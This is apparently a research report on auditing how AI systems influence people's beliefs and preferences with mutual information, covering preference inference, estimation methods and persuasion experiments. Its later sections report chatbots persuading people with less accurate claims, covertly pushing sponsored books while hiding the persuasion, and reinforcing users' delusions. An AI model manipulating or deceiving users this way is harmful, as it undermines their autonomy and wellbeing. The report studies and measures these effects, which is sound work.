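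Beliefs and preferences are often hard to separate in real cases, because beliefs shape what people want. Kanwal and Tran model them as separate variables, but they also describe their own earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed the students' educational preferences. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that a person's goals are partly undetermined and that even plain facts can change them. A commenter on the post replies that some of Byrnes's examples involve changes to predictions and plans, not preferences.

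Whether the reply works depends on what the person already cared about. Suppose a woman stops wanting meat after learning how farms treat pigs. If she had always cared about animals, she has only changed her plan. If she had never thought about animals, there may be no fact about which of her preferences were final, and the auditor has to decide how to classify the change.

### What behaviour leaves open

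An auditor who distrusts surveys might try to infer preferences from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods do this by looking for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a condition called identifiability for a related problem, learning from people's stated comparisons. The condition is met if unlimited data would contain enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

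*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward function if we don't know how rational the person is. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is p(R). Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not recover R, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, such as one that produces it regardless of R. For example, a man who bets every night may want to gamble and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to save and be very bad at doing so.

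Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours absurd explanations. They treat an explanation as a pair, what the person wants and how they act on it, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. In one absurd explanation, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In another, all they want at any moment is to do whatever they are doing. Neither is much longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Any explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and systematically pursues the reverse of what they want.

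These explanations give very different values for a system's influence on preferences. If people want nothing, their preferences never vary, and the mutual information is zero whatever the system does. If people want only to do what they are doing, their preferences change whenever their behaviour does, and the mutual information is as high as it is for behaviour. The double negative leaves the mutual information unchanged, because reversing everyone's reward function only relabels the states. The same reversal would be disastrous for an assistant trying to give people what they want.

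The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it informally, pointing out that human biases are intricate, that cultures differ over what is rational, and that thousands of years of study have produced no simple formula. A critic can accept all this and still hold that the sensible explanation is the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd explanations are built from the behaviour, so they can't be much shorter than that. The argument would also seem to count against using simplicity in physics, where it appears to work well even though "the laws of nature say that exactly these events happen" is an equally absurd explanation. The critic may be right about the absurd explanations, but the double negative still leaves the problem of telling a sensible explanation from its opposite.

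Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, which suggests to them that people share assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions encode beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds some assumptions of this kind into a program that infers preferences together with any false beliefs and any tendency to overvalue the present. A few actions often fit several sets of preferences, so the program gives each explanation a probability. These probabilities help predict how plausible human judges find the explanations.

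Knowing how a person reasons would also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, Alice, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer could tell from her reasoning which aim she had, provided they knew what each step meant.

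Even asking Alice directly requires assumptions. *Human irrationality* (2021) points out that biases affect people's reports of their preferences as well as their behaviour, so a researcher who is wrong about the biases will misread both.

Many of these methods also assume that the person does not change while the program observes them, which fits poorly with studying influence. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) test this assumption in simulation. A simulated person learns to move around a grid, with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. A program that treated the learner as unchanging gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%. Programs that allowed for learning usually did much better, even when they had some details of the learning process wrong. The reward function was fixed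 throughout, so all the change in behaviour came from learning. An auditor who ignored learning could easily mistake the changed behaviour for a change in preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use their model to describe manipulation by a system that can either leave a person alone or make them behave exactly like someone with a different reward function, which the system chooses. The manipulated person can be described either as now wanting what the system chose, or as wanting what they always wanted but having had their reward function overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, meaning an outcome much worse, by their own reward function, than the best one available.

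On the second description, the reward function never changes, so its mutual information with the action is zero, even for coercive brain surgery, Armstrong and Mindermann's most extreme example. An auditor would also have to record behaviour to detect any effect. The definition also has no natural zero point, as they acknowledge. A system that leaves someone less than perfectly rational counts as overriding them too.

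### How long to wait

The delay k matters as much as the choice of variable, because many effects fade. Suppose the 20-point gap between the readers of two articles halves every month, while average support stays at 60%. The mutual information then falls from 0.030 bits to 0.008 after one month and 0.002 after two. An auditor who waits two months may conclude that the articles had no effect, while one who measures immediately can't tell whether the effect will last.

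Other effects appear late. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticise a draft of the European Union's AI law for covering only distorted behaviour, because a system could distort someone's preferences now and change their behaviour much later. A voter who loses trust in a party in spring may do nothing differently until the election in autumn. In summer, a good survey of attitudes would detect an effect that a study of behaviour would measure as zero bits.

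In theory, a late effect like this means the auditor's variable left something out. If Sk included everything about the person and their surroundings that affects what happens next, the next state would depend on the action only through Sk. The mutual information could then never rise with time, by the data-processing inequality. When it does rise, the omitted factor may be an unrecorded belief, a new group of friends, or the system's own memory of the user.

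Entrenchment is harder to notice because it looks like no change. Suppose a group of teenagers all oppose a policy, and 40% of them would come to support it over the next five years, but a news feed prevents this by repeatedly showing them arguments against it. If a coin flip decides who gets the feed, the mutual information after five years is 0.24 bits, even though only the teenagers without the feed have changed their views. After a week it would be close to zero, because hardly anyone in either group would have changed yet. If every teenager gets the feed, the mutual information is zero at any delay, and only a comparison with a baseline reveals the influence.

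People's preferences can also change just because time passes. Kanwal and Tran describe how people plan to wait for a larger reward when both options are far off, then switch to the earlier one as it gets close. Someone may choose fruit on Monday for Friday's dessert, then choose cake on Friday, even though no one influenced them. A before-and-after study should therefore ask each question the same length of time before the choice it concerns.

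No single delay suits all these cases. To assess whether a person would stand by the way things went, Kanwal and Tran use the person's preferences at a fixed end date, mainly for simplicity, and mention a window of time as an alternative. An auditor can choose several delays in advance and report the results for all of them, so that no one can pick the most favorable result afterwards. The auditor can also compute the mutual information between the action and the whole sequence of later states, I(A;S₁…Sₙ). This is never lower than the value at any single delay, so it includes effects that fade and effects that appear late. However, the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with n that a reliable estimate may need far more people than most studies can recruit.

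## Estimating the measure from data

The calculations so far used known probabilities, such as 70% support after one article and 50% after the other. A researcher has to estimate these probabilities from a sample of people, and when the sample is small, the resulting estimate of mutual information is usually too high. The estimate can be substantial even when the system had no effect.

An auditor who can run an experiment might proceed as follows:

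1. Choose the actions to compare, the delay k and the categories of answer before collecting any data.
2. Record each person's earlier state, S0.
3. Assign the actions at random, so that any dependence reflects influence.
4. Measure Sk after the same delay for everyone, and note how many people drop out after each action.
5. Estimate I(A;Sk), or I(A;Sk | S0) if the effect may depend on what people already thought.
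6. Subtract the bias expected for a sample of that size.
7. Shuffle the actions among the participants many times, and check how often the shuffled data give an estimate as high as the real one.
8. Report the corrected estimate with an interval and the number of people.

Dropout can undo the randomisation. If one article annoys readers who disagree with it so much that they skip the later survey, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable.

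### Counting answers

When actions and answers both fall into categories, the simplest method is the plug-in estimate, which uses the sample proportions in the formula in place of the true probabilities. If 100 people take part, 50 for each of two articles, and the articles have no effect, support in the two groups will still typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance, for example 55% against 45%. The plug-in estimate for that gap is 0.007 bits, whichever group shows more support. Over many studies, the chance differences in percentage points average out to zero, but the mutual information estimates average above zero because they are never negative. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that this bias arises in general because mutual information is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so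 even unbiased proportions produce a biased estimate.

With r possible actions, c possible answers and N people, the bias in bits is approximately

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For two articles, a yes-or-no answer and 100 people, the upward bias is again 0.007 bits. The true value in the two-article example was 0.030 bits, so estimates from studies of this size would average 0.037 bits.

The same quantities give a significance test. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares how well the data fit with and without a link between action and answer, and it equals 2N ln 2 times the uncorrected estimate in bits. If there is no link, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. An estimate of 0.03 bits has a p-value of about 0.04 with 100 people and 0.004 with 200. If the true value is 0.03 bits, a study of 100 people will reach p < 0.05 only about half the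 time, and a study needs about 190 people to reach it 80% of the time.

The bias grows quickly as a study becomes more detailed. The last column of this table gives the value that the estimate would exceed by chance alone in one study out of 20.

| Actions and answers | People | Bias in bits | Exceeded by chance in 5% of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 articles, yes or no | 100 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 2 articles, yes or no | 200 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
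| 2 articles, seven-point scale | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 2 articles, seven-point scale, conditioning on a seven-point S0 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 50 messages, seven-point scale | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 50 messages, seven-point scale | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

Conditioning on S0 multiplies the bias by the number of earlier states, because the auditor is in effect running a separate small study for each state. With 50 messages and 1,000 people, the bias is 0.21 bits, seven times a true effect of 0.03 bits. Subtracting the bias gives the right answer on average, but the estimate still varies so much between studies that a true effect of 0.03 bits would be significant only about half the time.

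Sorting the 50 messages into two types beforehand, such as friendly and formal, may be better because it reduces the bias to 0.004 bits. However, merging categories hides any differences between messages of the same type, so it can lower the true mutual information but never raise it.

The formulas also become unreliable when many combinations of action and answer contain only one or two people. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) warns that the first correction term is often not enough. To avoid the problem, the auditor can keep everyone's answers, randomly reassign the actions among them and recompute the estimate, repeating this shuffle 999 times. If nine of the shuffled estimates are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The average shuffled estimate also measures the bias when there is no influence. For a conditional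 estimate, the auditor shuffles only among people with the same S0. If whole classrooms received the same message, the auditor has to shuffle whole classrooms, because the test would otherwise treat pupils who influence each other as independent.

A significant result can still be very imprecise. With 1,000 people, an approximate 95% interval for the articles' 0.030 bits is 0.012 to 0.048, and halving its width takes four times as many people. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) avoids approximations by deriving a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true probabilities are. For two articles and a yes-or-no answer, this is about four million people for an interval of 0.03 bits on either side of the estimate. The paper also gives a tighter version that uses the observed proportions.

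### Ratings and other continuous quantities

Suppose a news feed shows each user a random amount of political video, from 0 to 60 minutes a day, and users later rate their trust in politicians in a survey, on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. We can estimate the mutual information between the two numbers by sorting each into bins and counting the users in each combination of bins, but wide bins hide detail and narrow ones contain too few people.

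Kraskov and colleagues use the distances between people instead. Think of each person as a point on a graph, with minutes on one axis and trust on the other, after putting both on a similar scale. The distance between two people is their difference in minutes or their difference in trust, whichever is larger. For each person, the method finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour (this k is a number of neighbours, not a delay). It then counts how many others are closer than that in minutes alone, nₓ, and how many are closer in trust alone, nᵧ. The estimate, with natural logarithms, is

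I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

With 1,000 people and k = 10, the estimate is zero if each person has about 97 others within the distance to their tenth nearest neighbour in minutes, and about 97 in trust. If video strongly affects trust, people with similar minutes also have similar trust, so the tenth neighbour is nearer and fewer people fall within that distance on either measure. If both counts fall to 68, the estimate is about 1 bit.

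In every case Kraskov and colleagues tried, the estimate averaged zero when the two quantities were independent, but they could not prove that this always holds. This property is useful for auditing a system that may have no influence. Any single estimate will still be a little above or below zero, so the auditor also needs the shuffle test.

The standard nearest-neighbour estimator assumes that both variables are continuous. This does not hold in an experiment with two articles and a trust rating, because the action is categorical and many people may give exactly the same rating. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the estimator to mixtures of discrete and continuous data and to conditional mutual information, so it can also condition on S0.

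### Text

If the later state is a paragraph that each person writes about the policy, almost no two paragraphs will be the same, and counting is useless. Neural estimators train a network to recognise which action goes with which paragraph. *MINE* (2018) uses a lower bound by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(A;Sk) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs)

A true pair is an action and the paragraph written by the person who received it. The auditor makes mismatched pairs by combining each action with a random person's paragraph. The network assigns every pair a score T, and training adjusts the scores to maximize the right-hand side. The best possible score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the paragraph is after that action than in general, and with this score the two sides are equal.

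A network with enough capacity can memorise the true pairs and give them huge scores while scoring every mismatched pair zero, which leaves the estimate with no upper limit. The auditor should therefore train the network on some of the participants and compute the estimate on others. Even then, the second average is hard to estimate, because a few mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate it, and the sample may contain none of them.

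van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a steadier alternative called InfoNCE. The network receives one action and K paragraphs, only one of which comes from a person who received that action as part of a true pair. It gives each paragraph a probability of being the right one, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. The estimate is

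log₂ K − average penalty

Guessing at random gives a penalty of log₂ K and an estimate of zero. The estimate can never exceed log₂ K, because the penalty can't fall below zero. K is usually the batch size, the number of examples the network processes at once. With a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits, and Abdelaleem and colleagues found that estimates levelled off near that limit when the true value was 8 bits.

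InfoNCE also gives too low an estimate when the true value is well below the ceiling. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove that when the true value is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 with K = 64. By the same formula, a true value of 0.03 bits gives at most 0.0295 with K = 64, so the shortfall hardly matters for weak influence. They correct it by adding one more possible answer, that none of the K paragraphs belongs with the action. This determines the scale of the network's scores, which InfoNCE leaves partly undetermined, so averaging the logarithms of the scores over true pairs gives the mutual information directly. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) compares several related bounds, including one that can be adjusted to have less bias than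 InfoNCE but more variability.

In recent benchmarks, the best method depended on the data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested nearest-neighbour methods, neural bounds and generative methods (which model the data's whole distribution). Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few variables, low mutual information and a small sample. Generative methods did best with many variables and high mutual information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate mutual information when they had too little.

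The neural bounds failed on raw colour photographs but were nearly perfect after another network had first reduced each photograph to a short list of numbers. With 16 numbers per photograph, the method of Kraskov and colleagues had an error of at most 0.01 nats. An auditor could reduce each paragraph to a few numbers in the same way, but the photographs were an easy case because only the type of object shown linked each pair. For a paragraph, those numbers might keep the topic and tone but lose the belief the auditor wants to measure.

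Abdelaleem and colleagues check whether an estimate is reliable by splitting the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and averaging the estimates from each split. If these averages lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, extending the line to zero parts gives the value for unlimited data. If the averages follow a curve instead, they recommend reporting that the estimate has failed. The method also works for simple counts. In the two-article study with 100 people, the plug-in estimate averages 0.037 bits for the whole sample and 0.045 bits for halves, and extending the line through these values to zero parts gives 0.030 bits.

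In one test with 500 measurements on each side, the method recovered a true mutual information of 4 bits almost exactly from 256 samples. The method worked because only ten underlying dimensions produced the dependence. When there were 500 such dimensions, even 100,000 samples were not enough. It isn't clear which of these cases a person's written opinions resemble.

Imprecision is probably a bigger problem for measuring influence. In a standard test with a true value of 0.18 nats and 10,000 samples, the method gave an estimate of 0.18 ± 0.03 nats. That margin is about 0.04 bits, which is larger than the effect of the two articles. An auditor looking for ordinary persuasion should therefore prefer a few simple survey questions to free text, unless the study is very large.

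### Long conversations

A long conversation could in principle have hundreds of bits of mutual information with what someone later writes. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no one can establish such a value without making assumptions about the data. They consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound which is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With at least 50 samples, there is a 96% chance or more that this lower bound will be no higher than

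2 ln N + 5 nats

The largest lower bound that can be guaranteed is 27 bits for 1,000 people and 47 bits for a million. Doubling the number of people adds only 2 bits, so guaranteeing a lower bound of 200 bits would require about 10²⁹ people.

The proof relies on the fact that you can't tell from a sample how many rare outcomes exist. If there are somewhat more than N² outcomes, all equally likely, a sample of N people will hardly ever contain the same one twice, just as if there were infinitely many. But the entropy of that finite set is only about 2 ln N nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a lower bound that is valid in both cases can't be much higher than 2 ln N nats.

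The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee about an estimate, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict the later state without knowing the action and another to predict it from the action. The estimate is the first model's average log loss on new people minus the second's. These losses are the forecaster's two penalties, with trained models in place of the ideal forecaster. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on which model is further from ideal.

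The theorem also doesn't prevent estimation when the later state is a yes-or-no answer, since the mutual information is then at most 1 bit. Estimation is still difficult because every conversation is unique. Each transcript in the sample goes with exactly one answer, so the plug-in estimate equals the full entropy of the answers, even if the conversations had no effect. A transcript also contains the person's own words, which may reveal what they thought at the start.

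A simpler design is to randomly assign people to one of two versions of the assistant and treat the version as the action. The analysis is then the same as for the two articles, however long the conversations are. This design measures only the influence that differs between the versions.

### Logs without randomisation

Companies have far more records of ordinary use than of experiments. In the earlier example, half the readers used to support the policy, and 90% of them support it after reading either article. The other half used to oppose it, and 50% of them support it after reading X and 10% after reading Y. Suppose a recommender shows X to 80% of the former supporters and 20% of the former opponents, and shows Y to the rest. In its logs, support is 82% among readers of X and 26% among readers of Y, and the mutual information is 0.24 bits. If the articles were assigned at random, it would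 be 0.03 bits.

Reweighting can correct this by counting each person in inverse proportion to the probability of the action they received. A supporter who saw X counts 1.25 times, and an opponent who saw X counts five times. The weighted figures are 70% and 50%, which gives 0.03 bits again.

Three assumptions make the correction valid:

- People with the same recorded S0 who received different articles must be comparable in every other way that affects their later views. News such as the earlier bank failure would break this assumption unless the records included it.
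- Everyone must have had some chance of receiving each article. If opponents never see X, no weighting can show how they would have responded. If 1% of them see it, each of those counts 100 times, and the estimate depends on a handful of people.
- One reader's article must not affect another reader's views. This fails if readers discuss what they have read.

Only the second is easy to check in the logs. In a long conversation, the first has to hold at every turn, because the assistant's next message depends on how the person reacted to the last one. An auditor therefore has to record and adjust for the state just before each message, not just S0 at the start.

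The operator of a system is better placed than an outside researcher to estimate the system's influence, because it may know how the system chose each action. Many recommenders occasionally pick an item at random to learn what users like. If the operator saves the probability of each choice, it can treat those random picks as a small experiment. Without such randomness, the auditor should at least report how strongly an unrecorded common cause would have to affect both the system's actions and users' beliefs or preferences to account for the whole estimate.

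### Averages and individuals

Mutual information is an average, so a low value can hide severe effects on a few people. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each user of a chatbot gets a message that leads one in 100 recipients to adopt a dangerous delusion, and nobody adopts it without the message. The mutual information is 0.005 bits. A message assigned the same way that moves support for a brand of soap from 46% to 54% has almost the same mutual information. A study of 100 users would probably include nobody who adopted the delusion.

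The mutual information among the vulnerable users alone is a full bit, but the auditor doesn't know who they are. Analysing groups separately can help find them, but the estimate for each small group is biased upward. With 20 groups of 50 people and no influence, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.065 bits, twice the true effect of the articles. Auditors should therefore choose the groups in advance, correct for the number of groups, and confirm any surprising result with new participants.

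Even with unlimited data of this kind, researchers could not tell how strongly the articles influence each person. If 70% of readers support the policy after X and 50% after Y, X might have raised everyone's probability of support from 50% to 70%, for an average influence of 0.03 bits per person. Or the choice of article might have determined the answers of 20% of readers and had no effect on the rest, for an average of 0.2 bits. At the extreme, half of all readers might support the policy only after X and another 30% only after Y, for an average of 0.8 bits. The three cases produce the same survey results because each person reads only one article. Testing the same people repeatedly could distinguish the cases if the effects wore off between tests, but a changed belief may last.

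The average treatment effect, the difference between the average outcomes after two actions, is often the better number to report. For the two articles, it is 20 percentage points. It shows the direction of the change, random assignment makes the estimate unbiased at any sample size, and most readers will understand it. With 100 people, its 95% interval is about 1 to 39 points, a wide range that shows how little such a small study establishes. For two actions and a yes-or-no answer, the mutual information adds nothing to the two percentages.

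Mutual information is more useful when there are many actions, when outcomes have no natural order, or when an action pushes people in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of 0-to-100 ratings. An auditor who expects opposite effects could report the average effect for each group that might respond differently and use mutual information to check for changes those averages miss.

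## What studies of people and AI systems have measured

Researchers who study AI influence usually have people talk to an AI system, ask them for an opinion or a choice, and report the average effect in percentage points. The conversions into bits below are this report's own calculations from the published results.

### Political attitudes

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory with counterarguments tailored to them. This early experiment followed participants for two months. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Mutual information alone would not distinguish weakening these beliefs from promoting them.

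*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger experiments on political opinion, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The model argued for the position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

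Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than those told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Conversations with a model had an effect 41% to 52% larger than a 200-word message from the same model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

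*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled people. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The baseline was a chat with an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, in points |
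|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

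The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

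Most of the persuasive effect faded over time. One month after the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments after five to ten months, which they describe as a longer delay than in earlier studies of persuasion by conversational AI. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

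The loss is greater when measured in bits, because mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between groups when that gap is small. If the spread of ratings stayed the same, a drop to 15% of the AI's original effect would leave only about 2% of the original mutual information.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but we can't tell from this whether the other 11 points were changes of mind that wore off or answers that people never quite believed.

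### Single answers and opinionated chatbots

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found that even a short AI response can shift a person's opinion. In the study, 304 US adults rated 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion on a slider, read an AI-generated response to each, and rated it again. For the opinions, the AI supported the person's first view half the time and opposed it half the time. The share of opinions that matched the AI's position rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read the responses.

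This gives a lower limit on the mutual information. The AI's position has one bit of entropy, since it was equally likely to be for or against the statement. Someone who sees only the person's final opinion can guess the AI's position correctly 65.2% of the time, which leaves at most H(0.652) bits of uncertainty about it. So

I(A;Sk) ≥ 1 − H(0.652) = 1 − 0.932 = 0.068 bits.

Knowing the first opinion as well makes the influence easier to see. Suppose nobody abandoned a view that the AI had supported. Then 30.4% of views that it opposed must have flipped to produce the overall figure of 65.2%, and

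I(A;Sk | S0) = H(0.152) − ½H(0.304) = 0.615 − 0.443 = 0.172 bits.

The true value is probably somewhat lower, because people did sometimes move away from positions that the AI supported.

The experiment also varied the wording of the answers. Across both tasks, answers full of hedges such as "I'm not sure" moved beliefs by an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position. Neutral wording moved them by 15.6 points and emphatic wording by 13.2. Compared with hedged wording, only neutral wording made people significantly more likely to change sides. Answers with more facts, statistics and citations moved beliefs by a further 3.7 points, after adjusting for other factors.

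Participants misread the AI's position in about 10% of trials. They moved away from the position it had actually taken in 19.3% of trials, and from the position they thought it had taken in 12.2%. An auditor who records only what a system said will therefore count some misunderstandings as resistance to persuasion. Participants gave their second judgement straight after reading the answer, with their first one still marked on the slider, so the results don't measure lasting change.

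In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and had each discuss the question with one of three chatbots for five to ten rounds. One chatbot always disagreed with the user, another always agreed, and the third gave an argument for each side. Sixteen of 27 students changed their stance with the disagreeing chatbot, compared with 9 of 27 with the agreeing one and 9 of 29 with the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

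The estimated mutual information between the type of chatbot and whether the person changed stance is 0.048 bits. With three chatbots, two outcomes and 83 people, the expected bias is 0.017 bits, so the corrected estimate is 0.031 bits. Chance alone would produce an uncorrected estimate of at least 0.048 bits in about 6% of such studies, so the evidence of influence across all three chatbots is suggestive at best.

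The choice of outcome to record also matters. Before the conversation, 42 participants agreed with the statement and 37 disagreed. A chatbot that argues against each participant's stance could, like the tea-and-coffee advertiser, change many minds but leave the overall split close to even. Song and colleagues could still detect such changes because they compared each person's stance before and after the conversation.

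The chatbots also seem to have affected how participants treated another person in conversation. Each participant then discussed the topic with a member of the research team, who began by disagreeing with them. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of the relevant exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the disagreeing one. Participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, even though it changed the most minds.

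### Choices with consequences

People may report a new opinion without acting on it, so some researchers have measured choices instead. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and varied how the shop promoted those books.

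| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the chatbot tried to persuade. If a coin toss decides between those two chatbots, the mutual information between the toss and whether a person picks a sponsored book is

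H(0.440) − ½[H(0.268) + H(0.612)] = 0.990 − ½[0.839 + 0.964] = 0.089 bits, approximately.

This treats persuasion as a single action, although the chatbot was promoting particular books. Suppose that the shop draws the sponsored books afresh for each shopper and that the chatbot always tries to persuade. The action is now the list of sponsored books. Any given book has a 20% chance of being on the list, but the book a shopper picks has a 61.2% chance. The mutual information between the list and the pick is at least the divergence between these two chances:

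0.612 log₂(0.612/0.2) + 0.388 log₂(0.388/0.8) = 0.58 bits.

The same sales therefore give more than six times as many bits when the description of the action includes what the chatbot was selling.

After choosing, participants could exchange the book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that most people stood by their choices. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book, so the chatbot may have needed to shift only a weak preference. It may also have changed what people believed about a book without changing their taste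 in books.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested giving in a similar way. An AI system and 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a chat on another topic. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, so there is no sign that the first conversation left people more generous towards the charity.

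### Influence in both directions

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue and measured only its effect on the person. In ordinary use, the person also affects what the chatbot says next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates both effects from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many believed, for example, that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery.

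A language model labelled 390,447 messages by whether they endorsed a delusion, and flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional. This effect fades with every turn, and its strength and half-life are estimated separately for each route of influence.

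| Route of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns of the speaker affected) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An increase of 1.25 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.5. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while the chatbots' effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. Even so, a half-life of 0.81 means half the effect of a chatbot's message is gone before the user has taken one more turn. The influence on users persisted largely because the chatbots kept sending delusional replies. Their tendency to stay consistent with their own earlier messages helped sustain those replies.

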